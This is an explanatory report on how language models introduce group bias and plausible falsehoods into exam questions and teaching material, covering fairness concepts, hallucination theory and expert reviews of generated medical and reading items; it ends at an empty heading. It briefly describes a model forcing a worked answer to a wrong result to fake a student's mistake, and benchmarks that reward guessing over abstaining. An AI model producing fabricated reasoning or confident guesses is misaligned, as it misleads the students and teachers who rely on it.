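# Group Bias and Plausible Falsehoods in Tests and Teaching Material Written by Language Models

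## Test questions written by language models and the two failures at issue

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, now write exam questions, reading passages, worksheets and comments on student work. Teachers use them mostly to save time, while testing organisations also consider cost. *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (Lorié and Dadey, 2026) cites estimates that writing and reviewing a single question for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US government's survey of what pupils know, costs $3,700 on average and more than $20,000 for some question types. A model drafts a question in seconds, but the draft can fail in two ways that a quick reading easily misses. It may put some groups of students at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the subject, or it may read well but be false.

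### How a model writes an item

Test makers call a question, together with everything that belongs to it, an item. The simplest way to get an item from a model is to ask for one. A teacher quoted by the American Institutes for Research (AIR, 2026) tells a chatbot to write a Spanish reading passage at level A2 (upper beginner) using a given list of vocabulary, and to add the questions. Testing organisations use more elaborate methods. They may give the model a collection of good items to consult while it writes, or train an open model further on their own machines, partly because live test content has to stay secret.

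Staff at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American non-profit that runs the TOEFL and GRE tests, prompted GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to write passages in the style of an English proficiency test (Stowe, Longwill and colleagues, 2024, *Identifying Fairness Issues in Automatically Generated Testing Content*). They worked in rounds, with experts in test content judging each passage and staff rewriting the prompts to get better passages.

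The same paper divides an item into up to four parts. The example below shortens one of its sample passages, an advertisement for a gym, and adds a question for illustration.

- Stimulus (the passage, dialogue or scenario behind the question): A local gym offers two memberships. One month costs $50 and includes all classes and equipment. Three months cost $125 and include a free personal training session, with 10% off any further sessions.
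- Stem (the part that asks): What does a member get with the three-month membership but not with the one-month membership?
- Key (the answer that the test scores as correct): A free personal training session.
- Distractors (wrong options, which should look plausible but be clearly incorrect): Use of the equipment. A free month. Half-price personal training.

Many items have no stimulus, and an essay question has no distractors. Any part of an item can contain a fault. Stowe and colleagues looked only at stimuli, reasoning that these are usually the longest part and that a problem there carries over into the stem and the options.

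### "Critical failures"

In the ethics section of their paper, Stowe and colleagues warn that models may introduce subtle biases against disadvantaged groups or produce content that looks factual but is not. They call these "critical failures that need to be accounted for", and they want a human with relevant expertise to evaluate anything that goes into a real test. The paper itself is about fairness and says little about false content beyond this warning. Its experts labelled 601 generated passages, and the team tested automatic filters on them.

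They do not justify the word "critical", but it fits for two reasons. The first is that test results can have serious consequences. A TOEFL score can decide whether a university admits someone, and a licensing exam decides whether a nurse or a lawyer may practise. NCME, the US National Council on Measurement in Education, reserves the term "high-stakes test" for tests whose results have important, direct consequences of this kind. The second is that a faulty item goes to everyone who sits that version of the test, whereas a chatbot's false answer to one user misinforms only that user.

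Dunphy and Casey (2026), in *SEC apologises for error in Leaving Cert biology*, reported that a diagram in the higher-level biology paper of Ireland's national school-leaving exam in June 2026 labelled four daughter cells "2n", for two sets of chromosomes, instead of "n". The State Examinations Commission apologised and said that it had used no AI in developing the paper. The case shows that one false label can reach everyone who sits a national exam, and that people make such mistakes without AI. *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (2024), a case study of the Duolingo English Test, describes hallucinations (fluent statements that a model has made up) as unlikely in items written by humans. Professional item writers probably do rarely invent material outright, but they sometimes make factual errors.

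How much error is acceptable in a test depends on its use. Lorié and Dadey say that no item on a statewide exam should be incorrect, even at the field-testing stage, when test makers try out new questions on students. A classroom quiz does not have to meet the same standard, but Lorié and Dadey point out that a bad one can still affect a course grade or what the teacher decides to teach next.

### Unfair without a slur or a stereotype

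Test makers decide what makes an item unfair by starting from the construct, which is the knowledge or skill they want the test to measure. The Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* gives the example of a mathematics test with so much text that it ends up testing reading. The construct is mathematics, so the heavy language is construct-irrelevant content, meaning material that affects scores but has nothing to do with the construct. It most disadvantages students with learning disabilities and those still learning English.

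ETS (2022) bases the definition of fairness in its guidelines for fair tests on this idea. A test is valid to the extent that differences in scores come from the construct, and it is fair if it is equally valid for the different groups who take it. An item that requires irrelevant knowledge makes the test less valid, and it also makes the test less fair if lacking that knowledge hurts one group more than another.

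A gap in average scores therefore does not prove bias. ETS compares the test to a tape measure, which shows that adults are taller than children because the difference is real. Mathematics majors outscore English majors on the quantitative part of the GRE, and ETS attributes this to real differences in what they know. A score gap is a reason to investigate, but to show bias, investigators have to find something in the test that hinders one group.

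The best-known example from Stowe and colleagues contains nothing offensive. The test taker hears the question "You went to one of The Eras Tour shows, didn't you?" and has to judge whether "Yes–I love Taylor Swift!" is a suitable reply. It is, but only someone who knows that the Eras Tour was Taylor Swift's concert tour can tell. The item is meant to measure the ability to follow short spoken English, yet even some native speakers would probably get it wrong. If the question asked about "the music concert" instead, and the reply said that it was a great performance, the test taker would need to know only English.

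The original version contains nothing untrue and portrays no group negatively, so a filter for slurs and stereotypes would not flag it. A question about American pop music would also be fair in a course on that subject. The Fourth of July barbecue, another of the paper's examples, is out of place in an English test for international test takers but could suit a test of American customs. Whether an item is unfair depends on what the test is for, which is a good part of why general-purpose safeguards in chatbots are little help here.

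Besides missing knowledge, ETS counts emotional and physical barriers. An emotional barrier is material that provokes strong negative emotion for no reason connected with the test. Stowe and colleagues give the example of an exchange about a man in hospital with a bad case of Covid-19. A test taker who has just lost a relative may understand every word and still lose concentration. A physical barrier might be a complicated graph that a person with a visual disability cannot use, when a simpler question would have measured the same thing.

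More familiar kinds of bias also occur. *Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (2026) lists risks of generated items, including gendered and demographic stereotypes, examples that assume one culture or region, and language complex enough to disadvantage non-native speakers.

### Kinds of false content

False content is an untrue statement that a test, a lesson or a comment presents as true. It has five main types, and the gym item can illustrate those that concern answers.

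- A wrong key. The test scores "Use of the equipment" as correct, and students who read the passage properly lose the mark.
- Two correct options. Asked for another distractor, a model offers "A lower price per month". This sounds like a tempting mistake, but $125 for three months is about $41.67 a month, against $50, so the option is true.
- No correct option. The key reads "Two free personal training sessions", the passage promises one, and the other options are wrong too.
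- A false statement in the stimulus. The Irish diagram is a case of this. An invented gym can charge what it likes, but a passage about cell division or the French Revolution has to be right, even if every answer can be worked out from the passage alone.
- Invented feedback. A comment tells a student that her essay lacks a conclusion when it has one, or an explanation justifies an answer with a rule that does not exist.

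A distractor is also an untrue answer, but it does not belong on the list because the test does not present it as true. Test takers are meant to reject it, and the item works only if it is wrong. A distractor fails if it turns out to be correct, as with the price per month, or if it is so silly that nobody would choose it. A silly distractor makes for a poor item, but it does not give test takers false information.

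Some writers on testing would put a wrong key under unfairness. *Unfair items detection in educational measurement* (2012) sets three conditions for a fair item: students have had access to a detailed list of what the test covers, the wording is clear to all of them, and the key is correct. The idea has a simple mathematical form. Let g be a student's score on the whole test, scaled so that g = 1 stands for complete knowledge, and let the proportion of students at that level who get the item right be

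p(g) = b₀ + b₁g.

On a fair item, every student with complete knowledge answers correctly, so p(1) = 1 and b₀ + b₁ = 1. If the item's answer key is wrong, these students still choose the correct option but get no mark, so p(1) falls to 0, while some weaker students get the mark by mistake or by luck.

That is unfair in the everyday sense, but ETS's guidelines focus on a narrower kind of unfairness, harm that falls on some groups more than on others. In that sense the Taylor Swift item is unfair even though it is true, while a wrong key is false but may affect all groups equally. The two failures need different checks, because a reviewer has to ask who might not know the reference to catch the Taylor Swift item, and someone has to solve the question to catch a wrong key.

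### Items, teaching material, and comments on student work

Language models write both test items and teaching material for schools and testing bodies, and the two failures work differently in each. A flawed test item does harm only through its effect on scores. Teaching material, such as a study guide, a worked explanation or a reading passage for class, usually has no answer key or score, so a false sentence in it doesn't immediately lower anyone's score, but students learn the falsehood. ETS applies its fairness guidelines to its teaching materials as well as to its tests.

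Bias can arise differently in scores and comments on student work than in test items. Everyone who takes a test form sees the same items, and an unfair item disadvantages some of them because people bring different knowledge and experience to it. A comment is written for one student, so if the prompt or the essay reveals something about who that student is, a model may give two students different comments or marks for the same work.

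Comments and recommendations can also be harder for the person in charge to check. Lorié and Dadey contrast an experienced item writer, who can reject any draft she requests from a model and write her own, with a teacher who receives recommendations that a system has produced straight from students' test answers. The teacher cannot see how the system arrived at the recommendations and has little to judge them by.

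Teachers in the United States use AI much more for writing material than for assessing students' work. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) polled 545 teachers in April and May and found that 62% had used AI in their jobs. Of those, 69% (about 43% of all teachers polled) had used it to create study guides, quizzes or classroom materials, and 15% had used it for grading or written feedback.

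Teachers in England report different habits. *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser, 2026) uses data from Teacher Tapp, an app that surveys thousands of teachers every day. In late 2025, among those who had used AI for schoolwork, 50% used it to create quizzes, 45% for test materials and 46% for marking. The gap between this 46% and the other survey's 15% is too large to be sampling error, though differences in question wording may explain some of it. Wespieser adds that the use for marking "remains more limited in depth".

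There is less data on testing bodies. The e-Assessment Association's *AI in Assessment* (2026) reports that 44.4% of organisations already use AI in assessment, mainly for marking and writing questions, and another 43.1% plan to start. The survey drew 145 responses, but about half appear to come from technology vendors, and the percentages fit a base of 72 organisations. Half of those 72 are colleges, universities or vocational bodies, so the survey is weak evidence about exam boards. ETS describes 2025 as the year in which AI spread from writing test items to reviewing them and checking their alignment.

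Schools have mostly left teachers to work out their own rules for using AI. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 2,069 US public school teachers conducted in February and March. Only 18% had received formal guidance on how to use AI in their work, and 58% had received no guidance, formal or informal, on using it for grading and feedback.

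## How models come to write biased or false test content

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train it on an enormous body of text until it predicts well which words come next, which produces a base model. In post-training, they adjust the base model to answer questions, follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Pretraining rewards matching the text rather than accuracy or fairness to test takers, and post-training only partly corrects this.

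### Why true training text still yields falsehoods

Models repeat some of the mistakes in their training text. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model would write falsehoods even if every sentence in that text were true. They show that a model that fails at judging whether statements are valid must also fail at writing valid statements.

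Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into V, the valid ones, and E, the errors. The model gives every statement a probability, and err is the total probability of the errors, or the share of the model's output that is false. Now use the model as a judge. Half the statements put to it come from the training text and half come at random from E. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If mis is the share of these statements that the judge gets wrong, then

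err ≥ 2 × mis − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would fit the text better.

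The judge can fail in two ways. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. If it rejects true statements, the model gives little probability to some statements that appear in real text. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability on the rejected statements as real text does, but the true ones among them can receive a total of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to false ones.

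Suppose a model has to give the birthday of a minor poet, and the date appears nowhere in its training text. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. With no pattern to use, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the true one, and gets half its cases wrong. Since δ is zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost the same as the actual rate of 364/365.

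Models seldom misspell words or get Einstein's birthday wrong, because spelling follows patterns and his birthday appears in many places. They are more likely to get a fact wrong when it follows no pattern and is rarely repeated. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample indicates how likely the next observation is to be something new. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once probably has many more to find. Similarly, text in which many facts appear only once must leave out many similar facts, and a base model fills those gaps with inventions. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

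The 20% floor is approximate because it leaves out a correction for the size of the training set, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With a million examples, the correction is roughly 0.12, which together with a smaller term lowers the floor to about 8%. The correction is negligible with a billion examples.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with very simple models that generate a film record (actor, co-star, title and so on) one entry at a time, each based only on the entry before. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%. Calibration worsened at the same time, which kept the share of false records from reaching 100%, as the formula allows. Four small language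 models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, showed the same relationship on invented biographies.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately worsened the models' calibration by repeating a small part of the training material. This cut falsehoods by roughly 40% in a small T5 model and by 8–10% in the GPT-2 models. That is good evidence for the mechanism, but these models are far smaller and older than the ones teachers use.

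Other errors arise because language models process text in chunks, which makes it hard for them to count letters. DEEPSEEK, for example, is split into D, EEP, SEE and K. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, how many Ds the word contains, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering, counts letters reliably. A model that doesn't work this way could write an incorrect spelling exercise even for a common word.

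### Why models still guess after post-training

Post-training removes many falsehoods, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it would remove more if the field scored models differently. Most benchmarks, the tests on which developers compare models, give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 25% chance of being right therefore earns a quarter of a point on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". If benchmarks deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. If they deducted three points, the chance would have to be above 75%. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that the team examined gave no credit for abstaining.

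*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of this work, adds an experiment with four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions, first normally and then with a safeguard, under which it answered each question twice, compared its answers and abstained if they disagreed. With the safeguard, Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% of the questions to 9%, but its correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. The other three models showed the same pattern, so ranking models by accuracy would penalize a safeguard that made all four more reliable.

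The experiment establishes that accuracy scoring penalises abstention. It trained no models, so it cannot show how many of the falsehoods in current products exist because developers pursue such scores. Applying the finding to models that write questions, rather than answer them, is also an inference, though a plausible one. A multiple-choice item needs an answer key, and a model that has learned always to give an answer will supply one.

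### What the theory does not cover

The lower bound applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never write a falsehood. The theorem allows this because the program's output would be so unlike ordinary text that its calibration error δ would be large. Post-training can also damage calibration, so the theorem doesn't give a minimum error rate for a finished chatbot.

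A teacher who pastes in a textbook chapter, or uses a chatbot that searches the web, gives the model facts that may not have been in its training data. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces falsehoods, but they add that guessing still earns more points whenever a search finds nothing conclusive, and that search may not help with miscalculations.

The theory explains some known errors poorly. Book and article references usually appear in many places, so few of them should be facts that a model saw only once in training, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Anyone who asks a model for a reading list should expect that it may invent some of the entries.

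Theories of hallucination don't all define "fact" the same way. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is anything that the source of the training text contains. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 proof deals with real falsehoods, but it assumes that the training text has none.

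### Requests for harder questions

Both versions of the theory mostly concern requests for a particular fact. A model writing a quiz on the French Revolution, however, can usually choose its facts, and it will rarely make a mistake if it keeps to well-known events such as the storming of the Bastille. Asking for harder questions may make mistakes more likely. When a test measures recall, the easy way to make a question harder is to ask about a less famous person or event, and those are the facts that appear once in the training text or not at all.

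Theory and experiments support the second half of that argument, but the first half, that models respond to "make it harder" by using obscure facts, is conjecture. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) mentions earlier work that estimated a question's difficulty from how well known the people and places in it were, but that does not show how a chatbot responds when a teacher asks for harder questions.

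In mathematics and programming, there is direct evidence that pushing for difficulty produces faulty questions, though obscurity is not the cause. In *CoDiQ*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models to make a question more difficult, for up to eight rounds, stopping when a checking model judged the new version unsolvable or when it was easier than the last. The nine ordinary models in the comparison averaged between one and about four rounds. Longer reasoning made the questions harder but left fewer of them solvable, and Peng and colleagues describe some of the results as "fake hard". They then trained a model specially for the task and filtered its output. Human evaluators found just over 82% of the resulting questions solvable.

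They think this happens because a model struggles to write questions much harder than those it can reliably solve. That would also be a problem for answer keys, because a model can't reliably mark the right answer to a question it can't solve. Models also don't always write questions at the difficulty requested. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), questions that a model wrote to specified difficulty levels differed little in actual difficulty.

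### One true option and several false ones

A model writing a multiple-choice item has to produce one true option and several convincing false ones. Distractors closer to the truth are more tempting, but the model is also more likely to make them true by mistake, as happened with the gym's lower price per month.

The judging task in the theorem can help explain these errors, although Kalai and colleagues do not apply it to test items. A model that takes a falsehood for a truth writes a wrong key, and one that takes a truth for a falsehood writes a distractor that is actually correct. Ordinary prose exposes mainly the first mistake, while a multiple-choice item exposes both, and each distractor is another chance to make the second.

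Simulating students' errors is a separate skill from reasoning correctly, and *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) found language models much worse at it. The gap is at least partly due to training. After a model was trained on material built from misconceptions, the share of its distractors that experts had also written rose by 64.6%.

*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) includes an example of a model failing to simulate a student's mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to act as a confident seventh-grader and make one plausible mistake that led to the answer 4 instead of the correct answer, 10. The model worked its way to 10 and then added a step that forced the result to 4, although the instructions allowed it to report that no single error would lead there. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a model's explanation of a student's mistake can describe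 one that no student would make.

Two other findings are harder to interpret. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that distractors from different models resembled one another and mostly differed from those written by people, though this does not necessarily make them worse. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* found that adding more answer options soon stopped making questions harder, and it hypothesizes that the model runs short of deceptive distractors.

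### How small error rates add up

An item with a stem, a key and three distractors has five components, and a fault in any of them can spoil it. Suppose, for illustration, that each component is sound 98% of the time. If faults occur independently, the item has about a 90% chance of being sound (0.98⁵), and a test of ten such items has about a 36% chance of being entirely sound (0.98⁵⁰). For a 90% chance of a faultless test, each component would have to be sound about 99.8% of the time.

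The independence assumption is doubtful, because a model that has misunderstood a topic may write both a wrong key and a distractor that happens to be true. If faults within an item always occurred together, but items were still independent of one another, 98% of items and about 82% of ten-item tests would be sound. If no item had two faults, the figures would be 90% and about 35%. Real tests probably fall between these extremes. Faults could also cluster across items, for instance when a whole quiz is based on the same false passage, so that some tests have many faults and others none.

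### Where group bias comes from

No comparable theorem exists for group bias, and there is less evidence about its causes. Explanations usually start with skewed training text. A base model reproduces the proportions of its text as well as its facts, so if nurses in that text are mostly women and engineers mostly men, its word problems will tend to show the same pattern. In *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, a review of 70 empirical studies of language models in education, Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025) report that models link names, dialects and other signs of identity with particular traits, occupations and behaviour, often in line with dominant cultural norms. This is better evidence that the associations exist than of where they come from. To trace them to the training text, researchers would have to change the text and see whether the associations changed, as Miao and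 Kearns did with facts.

Cultural defaults could arise in the same way. A teacher who asks for ten questions about percentages leaves the names, shops, currency and holidays to the model. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the passages about public holidays in the training text describe American ones. A base model that matches its text will then write about an American holiday 60% of the time, and if the software always picks the most likely option, it will do so every time. A moderate imbalance in the training text can therefore lead to output that always uses the same default. The Taylor Swift question from ETS fits this pattern but does not prove it. A proper test would compare prompts that name a setting with prompts that do not.

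Describing the test takers in the prompt does not solve every problem. AIR (2025) gave the model such a description, along with instructions on good item-writing practice, then tried out generated items on about 700 people. Some items still raised statistical flags, meaning that the pattern of answers looked wrong. Such flags can have causes unrelated to culture, such as an item being far too easy.

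When a model marks or comments on a student's work, the student's name, profile or regional dialect changes which words the model is likely to write next, because of associations it learned in training. Delikoura and colleagues cite research in which prompts with male-associated names drew more confident or positive assessments than equivalent prompts with female-associated names. They also cite findings that asking a model to play a role, such as a teacher, changes its tone and reasoning and has sometimes coincided with more stereotyping. These findings are about language models in general. Experiments that change only the student's identity or writing style would be needed to test whether they apply to feedback on schoolwork.

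Some adaptation to the student is legitimate, because a beginner in English needs simpler comments than a fluent speaker. It becomes a problem when the model infers the student's level from a surname instead of the essay.

Post-training may leave construct-irrelevant content in place because developers aim much of their safety work at slurs and stereotypes instead. Stowe and colleagues wrote a short prompt describing the biases documented in language models and had GPT-4 use it to screen 48 generated passages, half of them unfair by the test's standards. GPT-4 caught none of the unfair ones. They attribute this to stereotypes being rare in the material and its actual faults looking harmless out of context. The experiment tested instructions to a filter, so it only indirectly supports the idea that safety training misses these faults. A direct test would compare items that the same model wrote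 before and after that training.

Both failures may occur together in languages with less training text. If a language has few texts, more of the facts recorded in it appear once or never, and by the argument of Kalai and colleagues a base model should then invent more. With few local texts, the model may also fill its passages with settings from elsewhere. Both effects are conjecture, because a model may carry over what it has learned in English. The theorem does not show how much it carries over. It assumes there is only one way to write each fact, and Kalai and colleagues expect still more errors where there are several.

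## What experts find when they read generated questions

Most evidence about faults in generated questions comes from experts who read the questions and count the faults. *Validity of AI-generated multiple-choice questions in medical education* (Kıyak, Kaya and Emekli, 2026) reviewed 71 studies and found that most relied on expert review rather than students' answers. Expert review takes few resources and catches faults before anyone sits the test. But the count depends on which questions the experts saw and what they agreed to call a fault, and it means little without a count for human-written questions.

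### Wrong keys in medical questions

Many of the error counts come from medicine, probably because medical schools need a steady supply of new questions and a doctor can check an answer against a textbook. In the studies that Kıyak and colleagues reviewed, error rates ranged from under 1% to 45%. Most of those studies tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. Because the range is so wide, individual studies with clear conditions are more useful than an average.

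One of the few studies with a human-written control comes from Hong Kong. In *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (Law, So and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o wrote 100 questions for the exam that admits doctors to basic training in emergency medicine, and a team of 26 specialists wrote another 100 in the usual way. The model received the same sample questions and writing guides as the specialists. Six emergency physicians who had written none of the questions reviewed both sets, first individually and then as a group. The table shows the number of questions with each fault before anyone corrected them.

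| Fault | ChatGPT-4o (100 questions) | Human writers (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 6 | 4 |
| Several correct options, or none | 11 | 1 |
| Irrelevant to emergency medicine | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong level for the exam | 14 | 1 |
| Same or similar to another question | 14 | 7 |
| Ambiguous or unclear stem | 3 | 15 |
| Grammar or spelling error | 0 | 24 |
| Inappropriate, sexist or racist language | 0 | 3 |

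The abstract reports the factual errors, 6 against 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It omits the more telling figures in the second row, where 11 of the model's questions and 1 of the specialists' had several correct options or none. If both were equally prone to this fault, a gap that wide would turn up only about once in 200 such comparisons. Factual errors and a wrong number of correct options both count as false content. Some questions may have had both faults, so the number with false content is between 11 and 17 for the model and 4 or 5 for the specialists.

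This pattern fits the argument that every distractor gives a model another chance to write something true by mistake. It also shows that polished writing is weak evidence of a question's accuracy. The specialists made 24 grammar or spelling errors and the model made none, so a reviewer looking for careless writing would have had no warning of the model's mistakes.

The reviewers knew which questions the model had written, because hiding this would have disrupted the exam's normal production. Knowing this may have made them stricter or more lenient with those questions. Any such bias matters less for a wrong answer key, which they could check, than for a judgement such as "wrong level for the exam".

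Using the model saved a lot of writing time but hardly any reviewing time. Its questions took 24.5 person-hours in total, including 15 for review, while the human set took 96, including 17 for review.

### Newer models

Qin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for diabetic retinopathy multiple-choice question generation*, tested five newer models in March 2026. The team set the point to be tested and the difficulty for each of 60 questions on diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They then asked every model, in Chinese, to write all 60. Two retina specialists judged the results without knowing which model had written each question. The specialists used reference answers that the team had prepared from textbooks and guidelines before seeing any output.

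GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 gave an accurate key for all 60 questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 58, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Doubao, two other Chinese models, for 55 each. In total, 12 of 300 keys were faulty, or 4%. The standard was fairly strict, since a key also failed if it was ambiguous or if the model's own explanation contradicted it. However, a perfect score on only 60 questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

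The experts also rated how usable each question was, and these ratings are a poor guide to accuracy. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had five inaccurate keys, but the experts advised against only three of its questions. They therefore rated at least two questions with inaccurate keys as usable, as written or after minor revision. Correcting a key may well be a minor revision, but someone has to notice the error first.

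Newer models probably do write fewer wrong keys, but the difference between these results and the Hong Kong ones is not a reliable measure of two years of progress, because the tasks were very different. Law and colleagues asked for a whole exam covering anatomy, pathology, pharmacology and physiology, while Qin and colleagues asked for one question at a time on a specified point about a single disease. A fair comparison would give old and new models the same tasks. Qin and colleagues also did not include human-written questions for comparison, so their study can't show whether 4% is better or worse than an ophthalmologist would manage.

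Older studies also often lack a comparison with human-written questions. For *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (2026), Riehm, Nanji and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2024 and found 15 studies in medicine and related fields, only five of which made that comparison. They could pool accuracy results from just four studies, all of ChatGPT 3.5 or Bard, an early Google chatbot, and none with a human control. On average, 73% of the generated questions were correct, with an uncertainty range of 57% to 87%.

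Riehm and colleagues did find comparisons with human-written questions for other qualities. Experts scored GPT-4's questions about as highly for relevance, clarity and distractor quality, though a relevant, clear question can still have the wrong answer marked as correct. The analysis rests on two studies, and the team rated the certainty of all its findings as very low.

Published tallies of errors can be unreliable. *Large language models for generating medical examinations*, a review from 2024, has a table listing rates of wrong or alternative answers in several early studies: 6.6% in Klang and colleagues, 13% in Ayub and colleagues and 58% in Cheung and colleagues. The table also lists 64% of the questions in the Cheung study as medically irrelevant. Yet that study is one of the two behind another review's finding that GPT-4's questions were about as relevant as human ones. Unless the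 human-written questions were just as irrelevant, at least one of the reviews probably misreports the study, so the 58% deserves little weight.

### Reading questions and passages for schools

Counts of faults are harder to find outside medicine, but the same kinds occur in school subjects. IEA (2025), an international association that studies school achievement, found generated items in Polish with no correct answer and others with several.

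*Can Large Language Models Generate Reliable Test Items?*, presented at the American Educational Research Association's annual meeting in April 2026, examines the parts of an item separately, using RACE, a collection of reading questions from English exams in Chinese middle and high schools. Keys written by language models contained less hallucination than human-written keys, but their distractors contained more. The paper treats the distractor result and a weaker correlation between the accuracy of a model's keys and distractors as signs of unreliability.

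Both conclusions are odd, because distractors are supposed to be false. In the gym example, a measure of factual accuracy would give a low score to "Half-price personal training", a good distractor, and a high score to "A lower price per month", the faulty one.

In *Unsupervised Distractor Generation via Large Language Model Distilling and Counterfactual Contrastive Decoding* (2024), other researchers working with the same questions score answer options for faithfulness and prefer models whose distractors score low. On RACE, the correct answers average about 78 and the human-written distractors about 10. If the 2026 study used a similar measure, its result may mean that models write distractors that are more clearly wrong than human ones. That would make a second correct answer less likely, though it might also make the questions too easy.

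A score of this kind can't separate tempting wrong answers from irrelevant ones. "Half-price personal training" and "Free swimming lessons" are both false and would both score low, but the first could tempt someone who had misread the offer, while the second refers to something the advertisement never mentions. The abstract of the 2026 study doesn't define the measure or name the models, so the study's finding on distractors is not evidence of a fault.

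The finding on keys is easier to interpret. Models seem able to write a correct answer to a question about a passage they are given, but they may not be better at it than teachers. On the 2024 scale, answers that teachers had marked as correct averaged 78 rather than 100, so the scale probably gives lower scores to some correct answers that take some inference. A model could beat the human average by keeping closer to the wording of the passage.

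*Using AI-Generated Text in Reading Class?* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a 2025 study that asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and other tools for texts at third-grade and ninth-grade level. The texts for both levels were several grades too hard. Linling Shen, the study's lead author, told Schwartz that models have since become more accurate, but that she still gets good results only when she gives them a long list of constraints, such as how often particular words should appear.

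In a subject such as science, a text that is too hard can be unfair in the same way as a wordy mathematics test, even if it is accurate.

Schwartz also spoke to Julie Highsmith, a first-grade teacher in Florida who, with her colleagues, asked chatbots for decodable texts, which beginners use to practise letter–sound patterns they have already learned. The chatbots often included words with patterns the children had not yet learned. Thomas Juzek, a computational linguist at Florida State University, warned that a tool that rewrites an article for a lower reading level may also change its tone or meaning without the teacher noticing. These observations come from people who know the material well, but they don't include error rates, and Schwartz gives no count of false statements in generated passages.

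### The passages that ETS rejected

Fairness has received less attention than accuracy in this research. Notes published with the abstract of the review by Kıyak and colleagues list fairness among the subjects that still need study. For the Hong Kong exam, reviewers had only one fairness category, inappropriate, sexist or racist language, which they found in three human-written questions and no generated ones. That category does not cover reliance on irrelevant cultural knowledge, the fault in the Taylor Swift question.

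Stowe and colleagues collected 601 GPT-4 passages at ETS, all of which the English test's content developers had read and rejected. Content experts then reviewed the passages again and marked 118 (19.6%) in which fairness was at least part of the problem. They sorted these into two classes, each of which has its own chapter in ETS's fairness guidelines.

The first class, "Knowledge, Skill, and Ability", has 57 passages that call for irrelevant knowledge or experience. The second, "Emotion", has 74 that could upset some test takers. Since the two numbers add up to 131, 13 passages must belong to both.

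Stowe and colleagues also listed topics to avoid, based on what the experts had marked. They did not sort the list by class, but most entries are easy to place. Temperatures in Fahrenheit, local holidays and specialised legal or medical terms belong under knowledge, while car accidents, disease and housing shortages belong under emotion. Cruises and golf could go under either, because a test taker unfamiliar with them may lack the vocabulary and may also feel that the test was written for richer people.

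Some of the entries go much further than most teachers would. The list excludes romance and testing because they might cause anxiety, and it groups artificial intelligence with viruses as a hazardous technology. Such caution does little harm in an English test, where a passage can be about almost anything else, but a biology exam could hardly leave out disease. Even for English tests, Stowe and colleagues warn that flagging too much could make the content less diverse.

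The share of unfair passages varied with the type of task. Experts marked as unfair 26 of the 84 passages written for text completion (31%) and 12 of the 91 short talks (13%). The share was 18% for passages for reading aloud, which make up just over half of the collection. A different mix of tasks would therefore have given a different overall share.

The more serious problem is that 19.6% is a share of rejected passages, which ETS released because it could not publish the ones it had accepted. Stowe and colleagues don't report what share of GPT-4's passages staff rejected. If it was half, and none of the accepted passages were unfair, the rate for all generated passages would be 9.8%. If it was one in ten, the rate would be about 2%. Some accepted passages may have been unfair, though, which would raise the rate.

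Because staff kept rewriting the prompts, the collection also includes output from early prompts that nobody would use today. Stowe and colleagues released it so that others could build and test automatic filters. It shows what kinds of unfair content GPT-4 produced, but not how often a current model writes an unfair passage or whether human writers do so less often.

### When reviewers disagree about bias

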